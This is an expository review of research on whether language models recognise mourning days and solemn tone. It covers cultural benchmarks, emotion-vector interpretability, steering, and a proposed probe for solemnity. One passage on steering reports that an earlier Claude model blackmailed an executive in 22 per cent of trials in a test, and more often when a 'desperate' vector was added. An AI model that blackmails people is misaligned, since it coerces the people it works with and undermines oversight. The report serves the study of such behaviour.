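Huang and colleagues treat Chinese culture as uniform, and most tests of this kind do the same for every country. In *Common to Whom?* (2026), Madhusudan, More and colleagues tested whether this assumption holds for India. They asked five people in each of five regions about everyday customs and kept an answer for a region only if at least four of the five agreed on it. That left 515 questions, 109 of them about festivals and rituals.

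The researchers wrote sample questions by hand and had GPT-4 produce more like them. Several of the samples are about restrictions, such as which festivals restrict food or activities, whether particular days of the week have restrictions, and whether any holiday limits washing. Such restrictions are useful for judging tone because communities often use them to show that a day is serious, although people also fast before joyful feasts. Other samples are about which ornaments people avoid during mourning and which gestures show respect to the dead at a funeral.

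All five regions of India agreed on only 2 of the 109 questions about festivals and rituals, compared with 12 of the 53 about traffic and transport. The rules for agreement were strict. Two harvest festivals with different names counted as different answers, and a region with no clear majority answer could not be counted as agreeing with any other. Even so, a single "Indian" answer about a holiday will often be wrong somewhere in India.

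The researchers then named a region in each question and had eight models answer in one sentence. Except for Llama 3.3 70B, the models were newer than those in the calendar test, and they included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Only 13 to 21 per cent of the answers were fully correct.

| Model | Fully correct (%) | Partly correct (%) | Incorrect (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL | 20.9 | 61.3 | 17.8 |
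| GPT-5.2 | 18.6 | 67.6 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.1 | 75.3 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.4 | 75.3 | 11.3 |

The first column makes the models look much less accurate than they are, because the grading rules counted an answer as only partly correct if it added anything to the residents' answer, even something true. Of 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 were marked down only for added material. About one in ten of its answers was outright wrong, the lowest rate among the eight models.

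Including too much in an answer can still cause trouble when the subject is mourning. One question was which religious holidays in West India require people to avoid certain colours. Residents answered that people avoid black on auspicious holidays. Claude mentioned the new moon, periods of mourning, white at festivals, and Tuesdays and Saturdays. A designer choosing a colour for a festival card would have to work out which of these rules applied to festivals and which to mourning.

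Five people per region is a small sample, and Madhusudan and colleagues note that their online recruits may overrepresent Indians who speak English. The researchers also grouped participants only by region. Religion matters far more than region for Ashura, since a Shia family in Lucknow shares the day with Shia families in Hyderabad and not with its Hindu neighbours. A model could therefore score well on every region and still misjudge the day for a religious minority.

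### What people feel

Knowing that people fast on a certain day doesn't always reveal what they feel, because people fast in sorrow, in gratitude or in preparation for a feast. *CULEMO* comes closer to testing whether models know the feeling, with 400 questions about emotion in six countries. At least five people from each country chose joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral for every situation, and the majority choice became the right answer. Most of the questions begin "How would you feel", and the models had to pick from the same six labels.

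Germany and India had the same majority label for 29 per cent of the situations, and even the closest pairs of countries matched on only 55 per cent. These differences support the idea that a model needs to know whose feelings a question is about.

The small model Ministral-8B got the best score for any country, 72 per cent on the German questions in German. GPT-4 got 65 per cent for Mexico in Spanish, and no model did better than 41 per cent for India when the prompt named the country. But the German respondents had chosen "neutral" for 87 per cent of the situations, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have beaten every model on the German questions. In the United Arab Emirates, where 58 per cent of the labels were neutral, the same program would have come within a few points of the best model. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the models have or lack emotional knowledge.

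In two examples, GPT-4 gave the same answer for all six countries, although each prompt stated which country it was supposed to live in. When asked how people would feel if someone wore black to a wedding, it chose "neutral" every time, while the majority label was sadness in the United States and anger in Ethiopia. When asked about someone insulting a person's religion, it always chose "anger", but the majority chose "neutral" in the United States, Germany and India. However, a majority of five or so respondents is hardly a reliable guide to how a nation feels.

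The six labels would also fit a day of remembrance poorly. None of them covers pride in the dead or gratitude to them, so respondents would have to label these feelings "joy" or "neutral". They would probably label solemn respect "neutral" too, along with indifference.

### Whose holidays a model assumes

Many people who ask for a message never name their country. In 2023, *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* tested how early chatbots respond when no country is given by asking them, in 11 languages, to list ten public holidays. One Chinese list from ChatGPT included Thanksgiving, Halloween and St Patrick's Day, and an Arabic list put Thanksgiving after the two Eids.

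The study also included prompts for songs, books, mountains and other things, and counted how many items out of ten belonged to the culture of the prompt's language. ChatGPT averaged 7.3 in English and 1.4 in the other languages, and GPT-4 was similar, at 7.5 and 1.2. ERNIE, a model trained on a lot of Chinese as well as English, scored 7.6 in Chinese. Naming the culture in the prompt helped considerably with concrete things such as holidays. A request for "10 public holidays" doesn't specify a culture, so some of the foreign entries were defensible, though St Patrick's Day is hard to justify.

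These results are for older models, and later work gives a more mixed picture. In the chrysanthemum test, the language of the question made little difference overall. Llama averaged 74 per cent on customs in English and 72 per cent in each culture's own language, and DeepSeek's figures were almost the same. Models seem able to recognise facts about many cultures in many languages when a question names the culture, which is easier than choosing the right culture without a cue.

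The Indian study tested such choices directly with 79 multiple-choice questions, whose unlabeled options came from different regions. All eight models still chose the answers of Central and North India too often. GPT-5.2 chose Central India's answers 1.4 times as often as chance would predict, and West India's 0.7 times as often. Madhusudan and colleagues attribute the bias partly to the large amount of Hindi text online. The bias is milder than in the Thanksgiving lists but similar in kind, since a model with no other information defaults to the customs that its training text describes most often.

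This could matter a great deal for Ashura. Sunni Muslims far outnumber Shia Muslims worldwide, but much of what people write about Ashura concerns Shia mourning. Neither study shows whether a model would write for Sunni or Shia Muslims if a shop asked for an Ashura message without naming a country.

### Festivals as celebrations

Days of mourning are scarce in all of these tests. The 21 festivals in the calendar test include Valentine's Day, Halloween and the Persian New Year, but only the Chinese Ghost Festival, when families make offerings to the dead, is mainly about the dead. The test converts Hebrew dates but has no Hebrew festivals, so it leaves out the fast of Av. *CULEMO* prints 40 of its questions as examples, and none concerns a day of mourning. Qingming appears in the chrysanthemum question only as a setting in which the flowers would be appropriate.

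The calendar test includes the Islamic New Year on 1 Muharram. For many Shia Muslims, that date begins the ten days of mourning that lead up to Ashura. A model could convert the date correctly and still wish them a happy new year because of the holiday's name.

*SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 21,853 multiple-choice questions about Indian culture, sorted under 16 headings. It defines festivals, one of the largest headings, as "Celebrations marked by cultural or religious significance". Muharram and Good Friday are public holidays in India, but neither is a celebration in the ordinary sense. Under this definition, a question writer has to leave them out, put them under another heading such as religion, or treat them as celebrations.

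GPT-4o averaged 87 per cent on this test, far above the fully correct scores in the regional study. The results are hard to compare because choosing one of four options is much easier than writing an answer that a strict grader will accept. The questions also mostly test factual knowledge. For example, GPT-4o correctly answered what a *pandal* is (a temporary structure for worship at the Hindu festival of Durga Puja). A model could correctly answer a similar question about Muharram, such as what a *tazia* is (a replica of Husayn's tomb that mourners carry through the streets), and still write "Happy Muharram" on a shop's poster.

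Maji and colleagues could add a better question in the same format. It would describe a greeting that someone sends to a Shia colleague on the tenth of Muharram and ask whether it suits the day. Half the versions should contain a fitting message, so that a model can't score well by always objecting.

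## How models represent grief and joy internally

A model that writes "Happy Muharram" on a shop's poster may have no link between Muharram and mourning, or it may have one and fail to use it. To find out which, researchers have to examine the numbers the model computes as it reads the request. The most detailed work of this kind on emotion is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. It found patterns in these numbers for 171 emotions, including grief, joy and pride, and showed that changing the patterns changes what the model writes.

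### From stories to vectors

A language model processes text in a series of steps, or layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. An emotion vector is a direction in the space of these activations that corresponds to an emotion concept. The further a token's activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the concept at that token.

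Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words and 100 everyday topics, such as a cancelled surprise party or a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. For each pair, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories about a character with that emotion, 205,200 in all. The stories had to show the emotion through actions, body language and thoughts, without naming it or using a direct synonym. Otherwise, the "sad" vector might have detected little more than the word "sad".

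The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations. They averaged these over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear, and then over all the stories for the same emotion. From each emotion's average, a(e), they subtracted the average for all the emotions, m:

u(e) = a(e) − m.

This removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of English fiction. Some of what remained still had nothing to do with emotion. To deal with that, the researchers had the model read emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main directions in which its activations varied, keeping enough of them to account for half the variation. They then removed those directions from every emotion vector. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, who tried the method on models that anyone can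 download, write this step as

v(e) = u(e) − Σₖ (u(e) · pₖ) pₖ,

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the neutral directions, each of length one, and u(e) · pₖ measures how far u(e) extends along one of them.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token. If they average (5, 4) over the stories for "grief-stricken" and (4, 2) over all the stories, then the difference, u, is (1, 2). If neutral dialogues differ from one another mainly in the first number, that number probably reflects something like topic or layout. The procedure therefore sets the first number of u to zero, which leaves (0, 2) as the vector for "grief-stricken". The arithmetic is the same for real models, which have thousands of activations per token.

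### Pleasantness and intensity

Sofroniew and colleagues compared the vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The first component accounted for 26 per cent of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15 per cent and separated serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier psychology study, the first component correlated with valence ratings at 0.81 and the second with arousal ratings at 0.66.

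The researchers do not find this result surprising and expect that a much simpler analysis of word meanings would produce a similar one. It also helps little in telling solemn days from festive ones, because neither valence nor arousal measures solemnity.

Sorting the vectors into ten groups puts "grief-stricken", "grateful" and "proud" in three different groups, though a speaker at a war memorial might well express all three feelings in one sentence. "Grief-stricken" is grouped with "heartbroken" and "nostalgic", but also with "envious" and "worthless". "Grateful" is with "kind" and "hopeful", and "proud" is with "smug", "greedy" and "vindictive". The stories help explain where "proud" ended up. In one, a restaurant owner hears from an unknown half-sister and starts composing a text about the restaurant's six-month reservation list. The owner's pride is in personal success and is close to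 boasting.

The vectors' effects on wording are more encouraging. The researchers calculated which tokens each vector makes more or less likely to come next. The top five for "happy" were "excited", "excitement", "exciting" and the word pieces "happ" and "celeb", the last presumably from "celebrate". The top five for "sad" were "mour", as in "mourning", "grief", "tears", "lonely" and "crying". The five tokens that the "sad" vector suppressed most included "excited" and the exclamation mark, both of which would be out of place in a notice for a day of mourning.

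### The same party in good times and bad

The stories describe emotions at some length, but people asking for a message often give only a date. Sofroniew and colleagues also tried prompts in which the emotion depends on understanding the situation. In one, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol for pain and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 milligrams or a dangerous 8,000. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose, even though the prompts differed by one digit and the user sounded equally cheerful in both. "27 January" and "28 January" also differ by one digit, and a writer would have to know that the first is International Holocaust Remembrance Day to change their tone.

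Another test is about an anniversary party. A user who has been married for ten years says that things have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately. In both versions, the user then says that the couple are throwing a big party tomorrow with close friends and live music, and asks what to do. In early layers, the two versions differed most at the word "hard" or "good" and hardly at all over the description of the party. In later layers, the "happy" vector still differed during the description, with a peak at "throwing" and a small difference after that. Just before the reply, "happy" was much higher in the "really good" version.

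The model represents a party differently depending on what it has read before. Recognizing a solemn day takes a very similar ability, since a brass band or a crowd in a square can be part of either mourning or celebration. But the user in this test says that things have been hard, while a shop's request for 27 January contains no such clue. The Tylenol test is closer to the shop's request in that respect. Both examples are single prompts with one detail changed, so they illustrate an ability but don't measure how reliable it is.

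The researchers also used eight prompts in which the user's mood differs from the mood of a sensible answer, such as one from a user who has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. They read the vectors at the end of the user's message, at the last token before the reply, and over the first 20 tokens of the reply. Readings from just before the reply correlated with those from the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings from the end of the user's message. All of these readings come from the same vectors, so the correlation doesn't show that human readers would have perceived the predicted tone. It does suggest that researchers could often detect a cheerful draft before the model starts writing it.

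The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, rather than a lasting mood. A notice might begin by honouring the dead and end with "Have a fantastic weekend!", and nothing in the study points to a steady inner state that would prevent this. The model can still use its opening lines as context, which may be enough to keep the tone consistent.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found separate directions for the emotion of the person speaking and the emotion of the other person in a conversation. A letter of condolence depends on this distinction, because its writer should acknowledge the family's grief without claiming to share all of it. But each dialogue in the study had only two participants, so the dialogues can't show how a model represents a writer's obligations to the dead.

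### Changing the vectors

To test whether the vectors affect the model's writing, the researchers used steering, which means adding the vectors to the model's activations or subtracting them. In one example, a man called David is deeply saddened by his grandmother's death, and a friend asks how to help. Without steering, the model has David say that he feels lost without her. With the "sad" vector subtracted, he answers, "I'm so glad you're here. I'm really excited about this." The prompt still said that he was grieving, so including that fact was not enough for the model to get the tone right.

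Steering changed what the model did, as well as its tone. Without steering, an earlier version of the model blackmailed an executive in 22 per cent of trials in a test that gave it the chance. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong, while subtracting them made it harsher. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

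### A general shift towards restraint

To see whether post-training changed how strongly the model represents each emotion, the researchers measured the same vectors in the pretrained and finished models, again just before the reply. After post-training, vectors such as "brooding", "reflective", "gloomy" and "sad" were more active, while "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" were less active. The finished model was more restrained, with lower valence and arousal.

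The changes from post-training were much the same for neutral questions as for emotionally charged ones, with a correlation of 0.90, though they were somewhat larger for the charged ones. A shift that applies to everything may suit a day of mourning, but it doesn't help a model tell occasions apart. Suppose the "happy" vector reads 6 for a New Year message and 4 for a message for 27 January. If post-training lowers both by 2, the readings become 4 and 2, and the gap is still 2.

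The charged prompts also had little to do with public occasions. Many were about the assistant itself, such as those in which a user praises it effusively or asks how it feels about being retired. A model drafting a greeting for a shop writes in the shop's voice, so the draft can be cheerful even if the assistant's own manner is subdued. The comparison also assumes that each vector means the same thing before and after post-training, which the researchers consider likely but did not measure directly.

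### Which parts of a model produce a tone

Vectors summarise what a model represents at a given point, but they don't identify the parts that produce it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for those parts in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. They wrote 160 everyday scenarios with the help of GPT-4o-mini, gave each a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and banned explicit emotion words. The model then had to reply to every outcome in each of six tones (anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust), so it had to reply angrily, for instance, to the news that a brainstorming session had gone well. The researchers subtracted the average representation of the six replies to an event from the representation of each reply, which removed the subject matter and kept the tone. This is closer to register than the Anthropic stories are, because it concerns the manner of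 a reply rather than a character's feelings.

Each emotion's representation depended mainly on a few components. Switching off the two to four most important neurons (single computing units) in each layer sharply weakened the representation, while switching off as many as 128 had little further effect. The pattern was similar for attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers combined the important components into a "circuit" for each emotion. When they boosted a circuit, 99.65 per cent of replies had the intended tone without any instruction to adopt it. Telling the model which emotion to use worked about 99 per cent of the time, so the circuits are more useful for explaining tone than for controlling it.

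Results from a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, are more worrying for days of mourning. Steering it with emotion vectors worked more than 92 per cent of the time for happiness and surprise, but less than 5 per cent of the time for sadness, anger, fear and disgust. When told to write in each of the six tones, the model succeeded 84 to 96 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training made it harder to steer towards negative emotions. The steering settings may also have suited some emotions better than others. If Wang and colleagues are right, training meant to prevent harmful output could also make it harder for a model to adopt a sad tone unprompted.

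### How much holds for other models

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) is the closest replication of the Anthropic study. It used a pretrained-only version of Google's Gemma 2 27B and 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first component correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.72. The second correlated with arousal at 0.67, nearly the same as in Claude, but only with the full list of emotions and in the later layers, so Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated. Since this version of Gemma had no assistant training, pretraining alone must be enough to produce most of the pattern.

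Van der Ben and colleagues found correlations with valence of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, using only nine stories per emotion. These figures come from each model's best layer, so they are slightly inflated. The correlation with arousal depended heavily on which model had written the stories, never exceeding 0.21 with stories by Apertus but reaching 0.45 with stories by Gemma. In *Gemotions*, an informal replication on Gemma 4 31B, the second component separated hostile states from tranquil ones and didn't match arousal well. The evidence that models represent pleasantness is therefore strong, and much stronger than the evidence that they represent intensity.

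Hollowell also checked how much of the pattern comes from the words alone. Before the first layer, each token is represented by a set of numbers that doesn't depend on context. Vectors built from these numbers already correlated with valence at 0.48, but with arousal at only 0.18. A probe, which measures a concept from a model's activations, could therefore seem to detect sadness when it is mostly detecting sad vocabulary.

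The token on which a vector is most active can also be misleading. Hollowell searched 47,274 documents to find that token for each of Gemma's 171 vectors. For 90 of them, it was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Among the top documents, 148 contained the name of the emotion, but activity peaked on that word in only nine. The vectors still tended to be more active in emotional passages, so an average over a passage is more reliable than the most active token.

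The Tylenol and party tests have not been replicated on Gemma, but Hollowell tried 12 simpler situations from the Anthropic study, including one in which a user's dog has just died. On the strict test, the expected vector ranked first in none of them. That test used readings from the end of the user's message, which were also less informative in Claude, so it may understate what Gemma represents.

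### Emotions without occasions

Anthropic's list of emotions includes "grief-stricken", "reflective" and "awestruck", but not "solemn", "reverent" or "festive". None of the 100 story topics is a public observance. One of the closest is about someone who finds a dead parent's bucket list.

Adding the missing words to the list would not be enough, because an occasion can require a certain tone whatever people feel. A British shop's notice of a two-minute silence on 11 November could be fitting without sounding sad, even with a low reading on the "sad" vector. A joke about being lonely on Singles' Day, which falls on the same date in China, might produce a high reading.

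Combining existing vectors, such as "proud" and one for distress, is also unlikely to represent a proud but painful commemoration well. The "proud" vector comes from stories about personal success, and in *Gemotions* it pointed largely the opposite way from "overwhelmed", so adding the two would cancel out much of each.

### A probe for solemnity

It would be better to measure solemnity directly, separately from valence. The following design is a proposal, not a published experiment. It uses four kinds of text, so that pleasant and unpleasant feelings each appear in both solemn and light settings.

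| | Solemn | Light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasant | The town is proud of the forty men it lost defending the bridge. | The town is proud of the forty men who lost the tug-of-war. |
| Unpleasant | The town is weeping for the forty men it lost in the mine. | The town is weeping for the forty pies it lost to the rain. |

The two sentences in each row use the same emotional words, so counting those words can't separate them. Every text would end with the same sentence, such as "The band will play in the square at six," and researchers would take readings only from that sentence, as in the party test. Because its words are the same in every text, a probe that used only each token's fixed starting numbers would do no better than chance.

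Let A be the average activations for solemn pride, B for grief, C for festive pride and D for comic complaint. Two directions follow:

solemnity = (A + B) / 2 − (C + D) / 2

valence = (A + C) / 2 − (B + D) / 2.

Each side of the solemnity formula contains one pleasant and one unpleasant kind of text, so a general difference in pleasantness cancels out. If the probe works, solemn pride will score high on both solemnity and valence, grief only on solemnity, and festivity only on valence.

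The probe may detect death instead of solemnity, since both solemn examples mention it. The texts should therefore include solemn occasions without a death, such as an official apology or the swearing-in of new citizens, and light texts that mention death often, such as the comic verses that Mexicans write for the Day of the Dead. To separate solemnity from formality, they should also include informal condolences and very formal invitations to a pie-eating contest. People who observe these days should write many of the texts, since van der Ben and colleagues' results for arousal varied so much with the author.

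Researchers should build the probe from some occasions and test it on others, reporting separately how well it distinguishes solemn pride from grief and from festivity. They should also check that solemnity is more than a mixture of emotions that already have vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues made a similar check on vectors for people who hide an emotion. These vectors kept about 80 per cent of their length after the researchers removed nearly everything they shared with the ordinary emotion vectors.

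Researchers could then apply the probe to a plain request for a shop's message, once for 27 January and once for 28 January, taking a reading just before the model replies. A clearly higher solemnity score for 27 January would be evidence that the model had connected the date with a tone the request didn't hint at. Steering would show whether that representation affects the writing. If researchers added the solemnity direction while the model wrote about a town's liberation, readers should find the text graver but no less proud. A mournful text would suggest that the probe had captured grief rather than solemnity.

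## Whether models use what they know without being asked

A shop that asks a model for a message for 11 November may mention prices in pounds without naming its country. That is a cultural cue, a detail in a conversation that hints at the user's country or community. To use it, the model has to infer the country, recall that people there keep a silence on that date, and write accordingly. Tests of related tasks suggest that models are good at the first two steps and much less reliable at the third.

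### From a cue to an answer

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested separately whether models can infer a user's cultural context and whether they use it in their answers. Their data set, CAPRI, has 4,992 short conversations between a user and a chatbot, covering ten countries, each with a picture. In one, the user wants help with a thermometer marked in both Fahrenheit and Celsius, gives a name and a phone number, and then asks what temperature it shows. The answer should be in Celsius if the user is called Antoine and gives a French-format number, but in Fahrenheit if the user is called James and gives an American one. Other conversations ask about distance, speed, room size or price. Each conversation has versions with no cue to the user's country, one cue, two cues or a plain statement of the country.

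Let X be the conversation, B the user's background and y the answer. Ideally, the model should average over the backgrounds the user might have:

P(y | X) = Σ_B P(y | X, B) × P(B | X).

Here P(B | X) is the probability of each background given the conversation, and P(y | X, B) is the probability of the answer for a user with that background. Suppose a model assigns an 80 per cent probability to a user being French and 20 per cent to their being American. If it always gives French users Celsius and Americans Fahrenheit, it should answer this user in Celsius 80 per cent of the time.

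When the researchers asked models directly where the user came from, one cue raised accuracy from near zero to about 80 per cent, and two cues made it almost perfect. With no cues, models used local units 30 to 60 per cent of the time, because they could guess. That rate rose much more slowly, and after two cues it was still below their accuracy in naming the country. Stating the country narrowed the gap for every model except a small Llama. People with experience of the countries chose a fitting unit 91 per cent of the time when given the two-cue conversations.

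A model can score fairly well on units without adapting its answers at all. Most of the ten countries use metric units, so a program that always answered in metric units and US dollars would have got about 74 per cent. The prompt also included an instruction to suit the answer to the user's "preference and cultural background", a hint that a shop owner wouldn't give. With a plainer request, the gap could well be wider.

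The models' defaults are further evidence that the inferred country doesn't determine the answer. When given no conversation, the larger Qwen model named the United States as the user's country 94 per cent of the time. But models given no cues mostly answered in metric units, which Americans seldom use. Only prices followed an American default, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave all of them in dollars.

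Telling the models to infer the user's background before answering closed much of the gap. The best models then used local units at least as often as they guessed the country correctly when asked directly. Step-by-step reasoning without that instruction helped less. With the instruction, larger models were also more likely to connect the user's country to the answer explicitly in their reasoning, from 3 per cent of reasoning texts in the smallest Gemma model to 93 per cent in the largest. The largest models Miao and colleagues ran themselves had about 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the only commercial model was a fast, low-cost version of Gemini. Today's leading assistants are much stronger and often reason before they answer, so their gap may be smaller.

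### What units leave out

Units of measurement make a convenient test because each country has a standard, so an answer is either right or wrong. The researchers did have to leave out British distances and room sizes, because people in Britain mix metric and imperial units. Adapting units to the user is also fairly safe, since giving a French user Celsius hardly stereotypes anyone.

The tone of a message has no such standard. A widow and a tourist in Leeds both read temperatures in Celsius, but the same message on Remembrance Day may not suit them both. A model answering a question about temperature must also choose a unit, but it can write a complete and fluent message for a shop without considering what the date means. Tone may be easier in one respect, because the name of a day often indicates the right tone, while nothing in the word "temperature" points to Celsius.

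In CAPRI, the person who asks the question also reads the answer. But a business owner in Ohio who wants a message for customers in Kraków needs Polish conventions. For messages, B would therefore have to stand for the readers' background, and the conversation may contain no cue to it.

The formula also leaves out how much harm each mistake does, which matters little for units but a great deal for mourning. Suppose a model assigns a 70 per cent chance to a shop's customers being in China and a 30 per cent chance to their being in Britain. Under the formula, it would write a Singles' Day joke for 11 November seven times out of ten. But if a joke on Remembrance Day does ten times as much harm as a missed joke on Singles' Day, the expected harm is 0.3 × 10 = 3 for joking and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for sending nothing. The figure of ten is invented, but any figure above about 2.3 also favours sending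 nothing.

CAPRI's less objective questions come closer to testing tone. In 1,320 of the conversations, models had to choose a word for a time of day or an amount, such as "evening" or "some", and no answer counted as correct. Their choices varied more between countries as cues accumulated, which looks like adaptation to each country, although the first cue moved Gemini from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten. Tests of tone should check for shifts like this, because a model that became graver whenever a foreign name appeared would seem sensitive to culture but would use the wrong tone for every foreign festival.

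### Language as a cue

A model may also fail to act on the language of a request, though it can hardly miss it. In a small trial, CAPRI tested a Qwen model on 63 conversations about prices, translated into Korean, French and Portuguese. The model easily inferred the country, but it still gave prices in dollars 29 per cent of the time when language was the only cue, and 5 per cent of the time when there were two other cues.

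Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, give a neat example. When they asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, which is correct for most Japanese pumpkins. To measure the problem, they wrote questions with two possible answers, usually one local and one American, such as whether the most common alcoholic drink "around here" is rakı or whiskey. For Turkish, the gap between explicit and implicit context is

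gap = P(local answer | "I live in Turkey" and the question in English) − P(local answer | the question in Turkish).

Across seven models and several languages, the gap usually exceeded 10 percentage points. The largest gap was 68 points, for Aya, a small multilingual model, in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. Llama 3.1's gap fell from 37 points with 8 billion parameters to 20 with 70 billion.

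Putting a single local word before the question, such as "baklava" or "Istanbul" for Turkey, sharply reduced the gap for every model and language. If this carries over to holidays, a request that used the local name of a day would get a more fitting message than one that gave only the date. But these models only had to pick the local answer from the options given. Writing a message is more like the task in CAPRI, where models had to produce the unit themselves and one cue helped much less.

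The evidence closest to mourning comes from *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (Baluta, 2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in six languages. Baluta asked the model for meaningful ways to honour an elderly relative who had died. Even in Romanian, the replies left out the best-known Romanian Orthodox customs: the *parastas* (a memorial service), *pomană* (food or alms given in memory of the dead) and *coliva* (a sweet dish of boiled wheat). Baluta, a former language assessor with a very high level of Romanian, thought the advice read like a translated English template.

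The replies differed a little between languages. The Romanian advice began with telling friends, neighbours and former colleagues about the death, and its guidance on the ceremony started with the dead person's faith. The German advice began with private memories and mentioned religion halfway down a list.

This very small study used 12 prompts with three replies per language, so the finding about Orthodox customs rests on three Romanian replies to one prompt, and Baluta was the only rater. Baluta doesn't report asking Claude what a *parastas* is, so missing knowledge could explain the omission, though that seems unlikely for a model from 2026. Poor Romanian is also an unlikely explanation, because the same model described a rainy city by comparing umbrellas to mushrooms springing up after rain, which Baluta recognised as a distinctly Romanian image.

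The prompt didn't say the relative was Orthodox. Most Romanians are, but a reply that assumed it would upset some families. Claude could have mentioned the customs as something an Orthodox family might want.

### Stating the country, or steering towards it

Telling a model the country improves its answers, but it also makes longer texts slightly less varied and more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues gave models 24 open-ended prompts, 30 times each, with and without a stated country. One prompt asked for a new holiday and a description of how people celebrate it. The texts resembled one another slightly more when the country was stated. For Gemma 2 9B, the average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368, on a scale where identical texts would score 1. GPT-4o, as the judge, also rated them more stereotyped. A company that named Britain in every request might therefore get poppies in every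 November message, regardless of who the readers were.

The researchers then tried steering Gemma 2 9B instead, using the average difference between its activations with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". On the two-option questions for Turkey, where guessing would get 50 per cent, steering raised the share of local answers from 56 to 70 per cent, and stating the country raised it to 91 per cent. A steering vector built only from questions about first names raised the share of local answers to questions about cities from 43 to 67 per cent. The vector therefore isn't tied to one topic, and it might also help with holidays.

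Steered texts were more varied than those written with the country stated. GPT-4o judged them less stereotyped in every language except French, and more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish, though several of these differences are within the margin of error. Some of the published examples also confused neighbouring countries. Asked for a local dish, the model steered towards Russia offered "Ukrainian" borscht, and the model steered towards Turkey offered a Syrian dip. Such mix-ups would matter more in a letter of condolence than in a recipe, because including a neighbouring country's mourning customs could be worse than including none.

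### Knowing a custom and respecting it

A model could also bring up the right custom and treat it badly. In *AdaCultureSafe*, Kang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that know a custom also respect it. They collected about 4,800 descriptions of customs from 22 countries. For each description, a model wrote about five multiple-choice questions and five requests that insulted the custom, and people then checked them. One request asked for an argument that Chinese people should give up their concern with "face". Two models scored how respectful the replies were.

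| Model | Knowledge (% correct) | Respect (out of 100) | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.6 | 55.6 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.7 | 54.2 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1 | 59.9 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.2 | 71.2 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-Max | 94.4 | 84.6 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.2 | 51.4 | 0.03 |

The last column shows the correlation between knowledge and respect across customs within each model, and all the values are close to zero. A model was no more respectful about the customs it knew well than about the others. GPT-4o-mini had nearly the best knowledge and the lowest respect score.

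The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The models answered most questions correctly, so their knowledge of different customs varied little, which limits how strongly it could correlate with anything else. Among the Qwen models, those with more knowledge were also more respectful. Qwen3-Max's high score is somewhat suspect, though, because it wrote the insulting requests and was one of the two judges.

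A better test put false information about the customs into the prompt. Llama's accuracy fell by 37 points, but its respect score rose by 6.5. The respect score should have fallen too if it depended on understanding the customs. Kang and colleagues suspect that models learn particular customs in pretraining, while post-training adds a general politeness that makes little use of them.

These scores all come from replies to hostile requests. For example, when told to criticise Vietnamese ancestor worship, Llama wrote that spending money on it could look like "a moral failing". A shop's request for a holiday message isn't hostile, so the scores are better evidence of how readily a model goes along with a hostile user than of how it would write a message for a solemn day.

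The researchers' attempted remedy is more relevant to messages. They trained Llama to prefer replies that were respectful and used knowledge of the custom over both offensive replies and safe, generic ones. The Romanian advice on honouring a relative was generic in this way. Llama's average respect score rose from 55.6 to 67.6. The training examples were all about Chinese customs, but respect improved for all 22 countries, so the model may mostly have learned to resist insults in general. When the researchers repeated the test with false information after training, respect fell by 2.2 points, a small sign that the replies had begun to depend on what the model knew.

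### Asking instead of guessing

If models acted on every cue, they would risk stereotyping users. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found in *Stereotype or Personalization?* that chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations whether users stated their identity or only hinted at it. This held for four American racial groups and several popular models. The replies also obscured the influence of the user's identity.

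Nationality is a particularly poor guide to what a person mourns. Prices in shekels suggest that a shop is in Israel, but some of its customers may mourn the *nakba* rather than celebrate Independence Day. A name is even worse evidence, because relying on it means guessing a religion or ethnicity that the user never mentioned.

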